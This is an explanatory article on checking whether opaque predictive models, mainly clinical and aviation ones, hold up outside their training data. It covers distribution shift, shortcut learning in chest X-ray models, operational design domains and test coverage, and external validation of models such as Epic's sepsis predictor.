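# Testing whether an opaque predictive model holds outside its training data

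## Why a model can pass its tests and fail in use

A predictive model takes a description of a case and estimates some outcome, usually as a probability. It might use a chest X-ray to estimate the probability of pneumonia, or a customer's first month of purchases to estimate the probability that the customer ever buys again. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates match those outcomes. This procedure, not a developer, produces the rule that links cases to outcomes, and often nobody can read that rule. A model is opaque when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot see how it gets from one to the other, because it is too complex or proprietary.

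A predictive model has a training distribution, the population and conditions its training data came from, and a target distribution, the population and conditions in which people will use it. The two often differ, as when a hospital buys a model fitted on another hospital's patients, or a shop keeps using a model fitted on customers from two years ago. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A model has out-of-distribution validity for a stated use if its performance on the target distribution stays within a tolerance stated in advance. The use matters because a model good enough for deciding which X-ray a radiologist reads first may be far from good enough for deciding whether a patient can go home.

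### What a held-out test measures

Developers usually test a model on data withheld from it. They shuffle their cases with known outcomes, fit the model on most of them, use a small part to choose settings, and set the rest aside for a final test. A model that has merely memorised its training cases will score worse on this held-out test set than on those cases.

The method works because the cases were split at random. If all the cases came from a distribution P, training lowers the average error on one sample from P, and the average error on a second, untouched sample is a fair estimate of the error on P at large. But the procedure uses no data from the target distribution, Q, so ten thousand more held-out cases from P would make the estimate for P more precise without showing how the model performs on Q. Cross-validation, in which developers rotate the held-out part through the data and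 average the scores, has the same limit, as *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* points out.

A cleverer analysis of the same data cannot solve this problem. D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives an extreme case in which pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips. A near-perfect classifier is now almost always wrong, and nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. Any claim about the target distribution therefore needs either labelled data from it or an assumption about how it relates to the training distribution.

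The same chapter describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits. A random split into training and test data would have confirmed the result, because both sets would have included students. Among the patients the test was meant for, the sick and the healthy would not have differed in these ways.

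Such tests often measure discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases above non-cases. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in five of the patients given a 20% probability of disease should have it. A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Halving all the probabilities from a well-calibrated model would leave its ranking unchanged, but its predictions would then be half the observed frequencies.

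### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) describes which inputs turn up and how often, P(Y) how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X) how probable an outcome is for a given input. The joint distribution factors in two equivalent ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

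In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. D2L gives the example of a classifier fitted on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the model was not fitted on any cartoons.

In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model that is fitted in August and still in use during a winter outbreak. Many more patients have pneumonia in January, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August.

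In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, Americans in different regions have different names for soft drinks, so the right name for the same drink depends on where the speaker lives.

These terms overlap more than their definitions suggest, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) warns that the terminology is confusing. During the outbreak, the probability of pneumonia given a cough also rises, so P(Y|X) changes under label shift too. But under label shift P(X|Y) stays the same, which lets an analyst work out the consequences. Someone has to collect new outcomes after an arbitrary concept shift, because nothing comparable stays fixed.

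Which shift to expect depends on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in the inputs dominate in images, where people everywhere label the same picture the same way, while changes in P(Y|X) are common in tables of records, because the tables leave out variables that matter. Real cases mix the two, as in an example from *Robust Predictive Modeling*. In September 2013 an American online shop built a model to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year, using data on people who first bought between January and September 2012. The shop had launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion in October 2012, and the customers who came after it were different kinds of people who also behaved differently. A neural network's AUROC fell from 0.729 before the promotion to 0.676 after it, and a second type of model's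 fell from 0.736 to 0.686.

### A worked example of label shift

A hypothetical model flags patients who may have a disease. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning that it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have the disease, and its specificity is 90%, meaning that it wrongly flags 10 of every 100 who do not. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 10% have the disease, the model would flag 80 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so 80 of its 170 alarms, or 47%, would be correct.

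In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the same model flags 40 of 50 sick patients and 95 of 950 healthy ones, so 40 of 135 alarms are correct, or 30%. Its sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that if P(X|Y) stays fixed, so does the distribution of a fixed model's outputs for each true outcome. The AUROC therefore stays fixed too, since it only compares the scores of the sick with those of the healthy.

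The model is no longer calibrated at the second clinic. Suppose it correctly gives a patient at the first clinic a 50% probability of disease. The odds before the test were 1 to 9, so the patient's features must have multiplied them by nine. At the second clinic, the same features raise the odds from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19, so the correct probability is 32%. The model will still give 50%, an error that the AUROC alone would not reveal.

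### Shortcuts, and the chest X-ray study of 2018

Label shift doesn't change the link between disease and image. A worse failure occurs when the model never relied on that link and instead learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

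They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They used 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, and kept all the Indiana patients for testing. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

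A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. On Mount Sinai's test images alone it scored 0.805, and on the NIH's alone 0.733, close to the 0.802 and 0.750 scored by networks trained at one hospital only. Nearly all of the apparent gain from pooling came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked each patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore exaggerates what the network lost in Indiana, because the 0.931 did not measure its skill at finding pneumonia.

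Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to tell the hospitals apart from the image alone. It correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians lay in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but it was hardly necessary. When the researchers divided the image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

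A network can identify the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia network did. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied the training data. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals differed from group to group.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, held-out data from both | AUROC, Indiana |
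|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The held-out score rose as the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana scores are uncertain, since only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide, but the held-out scores were clearly inflated.

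Calibration was also poor across hospitals. The calibration slope, which is 1 when observed frequencies rise in step with predictions, ranged from 0.047 (trained at Mount Sinai, applied to the NIH) to 10.4 (the reverse). The labels may explain part of this, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted cases as positive more readily than the labelling at the other two sites did. Training and testing at one hospital would not have removed the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency-department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and one maker's machines stored images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

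Larger, newer models still have this problem. Pathology foundation models are large networks that turn images of tissue into numerical summaries, which others use to build diagnostic tools. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of them. Using the summaries from one, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the type of cancer with 83%. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, later retrained ten such models to ignore differences in scanner and stain, raising their average score on a robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. This was a company's evaluation of its own method, but the gain extended to five centres that the retraining had not used.

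*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to real chest X-rays. All the current models it tested then raised their scores for other diseases too. Some of these increases may be legitimate, since the generator often made unrequested changes that enlarged the heart, but it is hard to explain all of them that way.

### What reading the reasons would add

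If someone could have read the 2018 network's rule and found the metal token in it, they could have predicted the failure without any X-rays from Indiana. A held-out score measures performance on one distribution, but a model's reasons, if they can be read, also indicate the conditions under which that score will no longer hold. Knowing the reasons would also help in choosing between models, since two models with equal held-out scores can behave differently on other distributions.

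The online shop's analysts used SHAP values, which credit each input with a share of the prediction, and found that large email discounts were associated with customers leaving before the promotion but with customers staying afterwards. To find this reversal, they had to fit a second model to the later customers, whose outcomes took a year to arrive.

Many models in use do not allow even that much. The 2018 network had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, and Zech and colleagues said that only inexact tools were available for identifying which features drove its predictions. Cooke and colleagues judge that current tools can find shortcuts but cannot measure how much a shortcut affects performance. Owners keep other models closed. For example, the NIH labels in the 2018 study came from a proprietary program. How much safer a readable model would be is disputed, but testers of an opaque model have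 to work from its behaviour.

A model's users must first find out whether it holds in the target setting, which they cannot learn from a random split of the training data. They must also ask whether anyone would notice if it stopped holding, since true outcomes may arrive a year late or never. Even if the model holds, they must ask whether that is enough to justify acting on its predictions. Zech and colleagues point to models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that may learn to detect the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. Such a model could score well in every hospital that uses chest tubes and still miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has not yet been given a tube.

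## Stating the conditions under which the model must work

Suppose a supplier claims that its model detects collapsed lungs, and a hospital finds that it misses patients who have no chest tube. If the claim didn't state the range of cases it covers, the supplier can reply that it built the model for follow-up images, in which patients already have tubes. The supplier can explain away any failure like this. Successes also do little to support such a claim, since nobody can tell what share of the intended cases they represent. Similarly, anyone who sets the pass mark after seeing the score can choose whether the model passes.

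### Writing the statement

A hypothetical group of hospitals wants a model to reorder the radiologist's queue so that likely pneumonias come first. The group starts by writing down this intended use, because it determines the consequences of an error. If the model misses a patient's pneumonia, that patient waits longer, but a radiologist still sees the X-ray.

The group then lists what can vary from one X-ray to the next, such as the patient's age, the make of the machine and whether the patient stood or lay down. It gives each parameter a range (18 to 100 years, three named makes) and an expected frequency. Average performance depends on these frequencies. If the model finds 90% of pneumonias in standing patients and 60% in patients lying down, it finds 84% overall when a fifth of the pneumonia patients lie down, but 75% when half of them do. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in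 *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, recommend taking expected frequencies from real operations where possible. Otherwise, developers should try reference simulations, then an assumption grounded in physics, then expert knowledge or industry standards. If none of these is available, they should mark the parameter as undefined and investigate.

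Some parameters are correlated. Very ill patients, for example, are more likely to lie down and may also be older. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy, and the relations between parameters the ontology. In one of their examples, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. With only a list of ranges, a tester would have to include impossible combinations, such as hairpin turns at motorway speed.

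The hospitals also fix a metric and a tolerance before they see any results. They might require the model to find at least 80% of pneumonias at each hospital while flagging no more than 20% of all images. They should say how certain the result must be. A model that finds 32 of 40 pneumonias has found 80% of them, but the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 65% to 90%.

Finally, the group names the conditions it excludes, such as children and patients with chest tubes, and says what happens to those X-rays instead.

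### Target populations and operational design domains

In medicine, the conditions are usually a target population and a setting, such as adults with a cough who come to the emergency department of a general hospital. Engineers write an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they designed a system to work. The idea came from the car industry. Torens and Gupta write in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* that an aircraft's ODD might set a range of altitudes, a geographical boundary, the permitted lighting and weather, and hours of operation from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m.

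Testers can draw a random sample of patients from a target population, and the sample will reflect the frequencies of different conditions and the relations between parameters without anyone having to write them down. But two hospitals can both fit the population's description and still use different X-ray machines. An ODD names such conditions, so engineers can build test cases for rare ones and software can check whether an input is within range. However, whoever writes the ODD has to supply the frequencies and relations. A medical team can also add a list of machines to its target population, and an engineer can take the frequencies for an ODD from flight records.

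*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines an operational design domain (ODD) by its parameters, their admissible values and, where relevant, how often those values occur over given periods. The parameters may describe the environment (air temperature, dust), the operation of the aircraft (altitude, angle of attack) or the health of the system (whether it must cope with a failed sensor). The ranges define a region with one dimension per parameter, but the ODD is often only part of that region because some combinations of values cannot occur.

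A hypothetical model for take-off, for example, uses two parameters, altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound). The model's operational design domain (ODD) runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from sea level to 15,000 feet. The component that contains the model must also handle airports down to 1,300 feet below sea level, but the developers have too little data from such airports to train on.

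| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination the model must handle | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that does not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
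| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | 20,000 ft entered as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because its authors left out a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in unusually warm air |

Testers must create edge and corner cases deliberately, because a random sample will contain few of them. Outliers should never reach the model, but they can show that the ODD is too narrow. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the developers must either exclude these aircraft or raise the speed limit in the ODD to Mach 0.5. A second, independent sensor may reveal an inlier.

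### An ODD for a collision-avoidance system

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines ODDs for pyCASX, an experimental system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. pyCASX imitates ACAS X, whose precalculated data are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers, so it compresses the data into two neural networks, one for vertical advice (climb or descend) and one for horizontal advice (turn).

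The researchers first described how pilots would use the whole system, then divided the airspace into six layers to find what could vary, and refined the ranges using aviation standards. From this they worked out which conditions mattered to each network. For the vertical network, for instance, the difference in altitude between the two aircraft matters, but not the altitude of either. They recorded the conditions in a table, where each row includes or excludes a condition and gives its range, its distribution and the sensor that measures it. Anything missing from the table is assumed to be harmless, and developers must then validate that assumption.

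The researchers count 16 attributes in the ODD for the horizontal network, compared with six in an earlier ODD from the MLEAP research consortium. The additions include how fast the aircraft can turn and a requirement that the other aircraft be an aeroplane, which excludes helicopters. Nobody tested whether the longer list would have caught a failure that the shorter one missed, so the study shows only that the method produces more detail. The researchers filled in the distribution only for attributes with a single constant value, because the other distributions depend on data that developers have not yet collected. Their table also has no way to express a limit that applies only under certain flight rules.

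The table also lists the assumptions that the pilot's reaction time is zero seconds and that GPS makes no errors. No pilot reacts instantly, but a reviewer can object to that assumption because it is in the table.

### How much of the domain the tests reach

Writing down the ranges lets a tester calculate how much of the ODD a set of test cases covers. For example, if an ODD has six parameters and the tester divides each range into ten bins, there are 10⁶ = 1,000,000 joint cells, each a combination of six bins, one per parameter. Pairwise coverage, which European aviation guidance anticipates, is a weaker standard than covering every joint cell. It requires each combination of bins from any two parameters to appear in at least one test case. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations, so there are only 1,500 pairwise cells.

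A set of 1,500 test cases, one per pairwise cell, is more than enough to cover all those cells, since each case fills 15 of them. But the same set can reach at most 0.15% of the joint cells. Suppose a landing system fails only when a low sun, a wet runway and a strong crosswind occur together. The tests could include every pair of these conditions without combining all three.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep the number of joint cells small enough for tests to reach every relevant one. Developers first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and then look for dependencies among the rest. If a dependency follows from physics, they can use it to delete combinations that are impossible or harmless. If they have only estimated it from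 data, it can show that a combination is rare, but deleting rare combinations weakens the guarantee and needs the regulator's consent. They then divide each parameter's range into bins, using narrower bins where safety is more sensitive to the parameter, and list new tests for the cells that contain no data points.

The test case was VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that gives vertical advice. It has five variables: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the previous advisory (9 values). That makes 55,296,000 cells. The researchers gave the other aircraft's vertical speed a single bin because that aircraft always flew level in the simulations. They also gave the previous advisory a single bin because it does not describe the positions or movement of the aircraft. This left 100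 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

They then applied two constraints. A near collision requires a vertical gap of no more than 100 feet, and the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With τ minutes left, the largest gap that still matters is therefore

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200τ) feet,

where 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD. Ten seconds before the closest point this is 633 feet, so the researchers deleted cells with larger gaps. They also deleted cells in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells. Their file of 1.97 million rows, from simulations that nobody had designed for coverage, reached 2,001 of them, or 2.62%.

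A large amount of data can therefore cover very little of an operational design domain. The researchers' claim that their reduction preserved every safety-relevant combination is less convincing. The altitude limit is justified only if the other aircraft flies level. The second constraint removes combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart, although a wrong advisory could send one back towards the other. The previous advisory can take nine values, but they share a single bin, so a cell counts as covered even if the tests tried only one of them there. Stefani and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and stress that a cell counts as covered once a test has entered it, whether or not the model behaved correctly there.

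Coverage also depends on the range the developers choose. For vertical advice, Werner and colleagues allowed altitude differences of up to 10,000 feet, while the coverage study used 1,500 feet and the paper on coverage-driven verification used 2,800 feet. These were demonstrations, so the ranges did not need to agree. But in a real assessment, a developer could raise the coverage figure by narrowing the range, without running another test.

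Even data that reach most of the range may have the wrong proportions. In the coverage-driven verification paper, Stefani and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the expected share of the data in bin x and Q(x) the observed share. It is zero when the two match. If a developer expected two conditions equally often but the data were split 90 to 10 (invented numbers), the divergence would be 0.51, just above the 0.5 that the researchers treat as a failure. Their altitude data filled 89.65% of the bins but had a divergence of 1.04, because most of the values lay within 500 feet of zero and they had expected a much wider spread. A second measure, less sensitive to empty bins, rated the same data "good". The expected spread was itself an assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small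 altitude differences. The data may have been closer to reality than the target was.

### Variables that nobody named

Coverage calculations assume the list of parameters is complete, so they cannot reveal novelties caused by a missing parameter. In the take-off example, the ODD includes altitude and Mach number but not air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model receives two values that are both in range, and responds as it would to a different situation in cooler air. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may never catch this, because developers who knew to check temperature would have included it in the ODD. At best, the monitor might detect that the model's output is out of range.

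Developers are more likely to omit a condition when a model is opaque. As Werner and colleagues note, developers often do not know which patterns in the data most affect a network's predictions. An expert can list what affects pneumonia, but the network may rely on a shortcut. Few experts would have listed the metal token or the inverted colours in the 2018 X-rays.

Developers can make such omissions less likely by tracing the signal's path and listing everything that affects it along the way, as Werner and colleagues recommend. For an X-ray, that path runs from the patient through the machine to the stored file, so the exercise might well have uncovered the inverted colours. It would have helped less with the online shop's promotion, which changed the customers themselves. Developers can also revise the ODD as they learn from use. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe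 for Safety-Critical Systems?*, lists defining the ODD as the first step of traditional safety engineering, but adds that "design is never finished".

Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD from recorded data instead of relying on experts to write it. Their method gives any new condition a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each recorded one, and combines the scores as

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)).

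Two scores of 0.5, for instance, combine to 0.75. A condition belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold, which the developers set using held-out data. This method can capture relations between parameters that no expert could have written down. But it describes where data exist, which may not be where people need the model, so Werner and colleagues advise using existing datasets to find new attributes, not to generate the whole ODD. It also works only with recorded variables. Labelled cases from a new hospital avoid this limitation, because the hospital's unrecorded peculiarities still affect the images, and the model's errors can reveal a problem before anyone knows its cause.

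## Testing on labelled data from other places and times

External validation means measuring a finished model on labelled data from another place, time or population. It is the strongest direct test of out-of-distribution validity, because it measures the model's errors under new conditions. It also suits opaque models, because the tester needs only the model's outputs and the true outcomes, so a supplier can keep the model on its own server. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that the tester must apply the model exactly as its developers specified it. Refitting any part on the new data would produce a different model.

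### Holding out a period, a place or each site in turn

In a temporal design, developers fit a model on earlier cases and test it on later ones from the same place. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) fitted neural networks on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital for 2008–2010 and tested them on patients from 2017–2019. In predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, these networks had an AUROC 0.090 lower than networks fitted on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the older networks would miss about one more case than they had among patients from 2008–2010. Performance fell less for predictions of death, so a model's success with one outcome does not show that a similar model will succeed with another.

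In a geographic design, the test cases come from a different place than the training data, as the Indiana X-rays did in the 2018 pneumonia study. Patients, machines and record-keeping all change at once, so the test will not show which change caused a failure.

Developers with data from several sites can use a leave-one-site-out design, also called internal–external cross-validation. With six hospitals, they fit a model on five, test it on the sixth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test site once. The six results show how much performance varies between hospitals. However, developers usually fit the model they release on all six, so the design tests their method of building the model and not the released model. The buyer of a proprietary model cannot use this design, because it requires refitting. A group of buyers can instead run the same model, unchanged, at each of their hospitals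 and compare the results.

Researchers disagree on what to call these designs. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) classes a split of the development data by time or place as internal validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) counts a test on later patients from the same hospital as external. Anyone told by a supplier that a model is "externally validated" should therefore ask where and when the test cases arose.

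### Choosing cases that match the target setting

A test on the wrong patients can be as uninformative as a random split. Riley and colleagues advise testers to match the target setting's patients, measurement methods and timing of predictions. UK Biobank, a large British health database, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so a good result there doesn't show how a model performs on younger or older people. A model meant for use before an operation should receive only information available before the operation.

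Cleaner data can make a test less realistic. If nurses on a busy ward measure blood pressure hastily, careful research measurements do not reproduce the conditions of use. Van Calster and colleagues note that more accurate measurements can worsen a model's performance, because its developers fitted it to noisier ones.

The outcome labels need the same scrutiny. Van Calster and colleagues describe an exercise in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. If two hospitals label such images differently, a model can score differently at each even if it detects pneumonia equally well at both.

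Researchers often choose data because they are easy to get. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) found 84 studies that externally validated intensive-care models. Of these, 70 used the free American databases MIMIC, eICU or both, and MIMIC's patients all come from a single hospital. A German hospital learns little from such a test about how well a model would work on its own patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that developers should test a model meant for Germany at a range of German hospitals.

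### What to measure

The AUROC depends partly on how varied the patients are, since ranking is harder when everyone has a similar risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from testing on more uniform groups.

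Calibration needs at least two numbers. Testers can estimate them by fitting

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(p),

where p is the model's predicted probability and logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). The calibration slope is b, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. To find the calibration intercept, testers fix b at 1 and estimate a, which should be 0. A negative intercept means that the predictions are too high on average.

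Riley and colleagues give an example in which either number alone would mislead. They tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Observed deaths were 1.01 times the predicted number, which looks excellent, but the slope was 0.72 because the model overestimated the risk of the patients most likely to die. A plot of observed against predicted risk showed good agreement below 15%. The model might still be useful, since doctors' decisions are more likely to depend on risks of 5% to 10%.

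For that reason, testers should also report results at the threshold where someone will act. One such measure is net benefit, which for a threshold probability t is

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients.

A doctor who acts at a 10% risk accepts up to nine false alarms for each true one, so the model's net benefit is the number of true alarms minus a ninth of the false alarms, divided by the number of patients. Suppose a model runs at two hospitals, each with 1,000 patients, 50 of them sick (all numbers invented). At the first, it flags 40 sick and 190 healthy patients, for a net benefit of (40 − 21.1)/1,000, or about 0.019. At the second, it ranks patients equally well, so its AUROC is the same, but it overestimates their risks and more of them cross the 10% line. It flags 45 sick and 430 healthy patients, for a net benefit of (45 − 47.8)/1,000, or about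 −0.003. The second hospital would be better off without the model, because treating nobody has a net benefit of zero.

### How many cases, and how many sites

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of sick patients, since healthy ones contribute nothing to it. In an invented example, a hospital expects a sensitivity of 80% and wants a 95% confidence interval of 5 percentage points either side. It needs

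n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

patients with the disease. If 5% of patients have it, the hospital must collect 246/0.05 = 4,920 patients. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. With 100 cases, the interval in this example would be about 8 points either side, and with 200 about 5.5. The Indiana test in the pneumonia study had only 39.

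More patients from the same hospital cannot show how results vary between hospitals. In a second invented example, a model has a mean AUROC of 0.78 across many sites, and the true values vary between sites with a standard deviation of 0.04. If they follow a normal distribution, the AUROC at a new site should fall in the range

0.78 ± 1.96 × 0.04, or roughly 0.70 to 0.86,

in 95% of cases. This is a prediction interval. A confidence interval for the mean would be much narrower (0.76 to 0.80 with 16 sites), but a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model wants to know about itself, not the average. If its tolerance is an AUROC of at least 0.75, the chance that it falls short is about 23%.

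The calculation treats the standard deviation as known. If the tester estimated it from only five sites, the interval widens to about 0.66 to 0.90, even without counting sampling error within each site. That error also makes small sites look more different from one another than they are, so the tester should remove it before calculating the spread.

Real spreads can be wider still. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of a model that predicts death from COVID-19, using 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The prediction interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model might therefore predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

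### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model for predicting sepsis. It was a form of logistic regression, a relatively simple method, but Epic kept it proprietary. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *All models are local*, by Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), says Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems. Later studies put it at 0.60 to 0.64, the best known being *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) covers a larger set of external tests and gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

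One suspected cause is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model may have been partly detecting their suspicion.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built from decision trees, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The old version ran silently in the background, so the two could be compared on the same patients. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site.

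| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Cut-off score for 60% sensitivity | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This is good evidence that the new version is better, but weaker evidence that it transfers. All four systems fine-tuned the model on their own records before testing it, so the study is effectively four temporal validations of four locally adjusted models. The cut-offs also needed local adjustment, since Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's cut-off of 37. Wong and colleagues chose each cut-off from the results to make the sites comparable, whereas a hospital must choose one in advance. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alarms were not the most reliable, because sepsis was rarest there.

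On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and they left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These exclusions removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, with the largest share at Michigan. A sensitivity of 60% among Michigan's remaining cases is equivalent to detecting about 42% of all its cases.

The results also depend on the unit of analysis. The figures in the table count each hospital stay once. Wong and colleagues also checked each score separately to see whether sepsis followed within four hours, and found that staff would have had to investigate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one true case. They recommend that hospitals validate the model locally and silence repeated alerts. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the old one.

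### How much models usually lose

Epic's first model was not unusual. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Performance fell by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 49% of them, and by at least 0.10 for 24%. Most algorithms are never tested this way. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), a review of 535 deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019, found only 77 with external validation.

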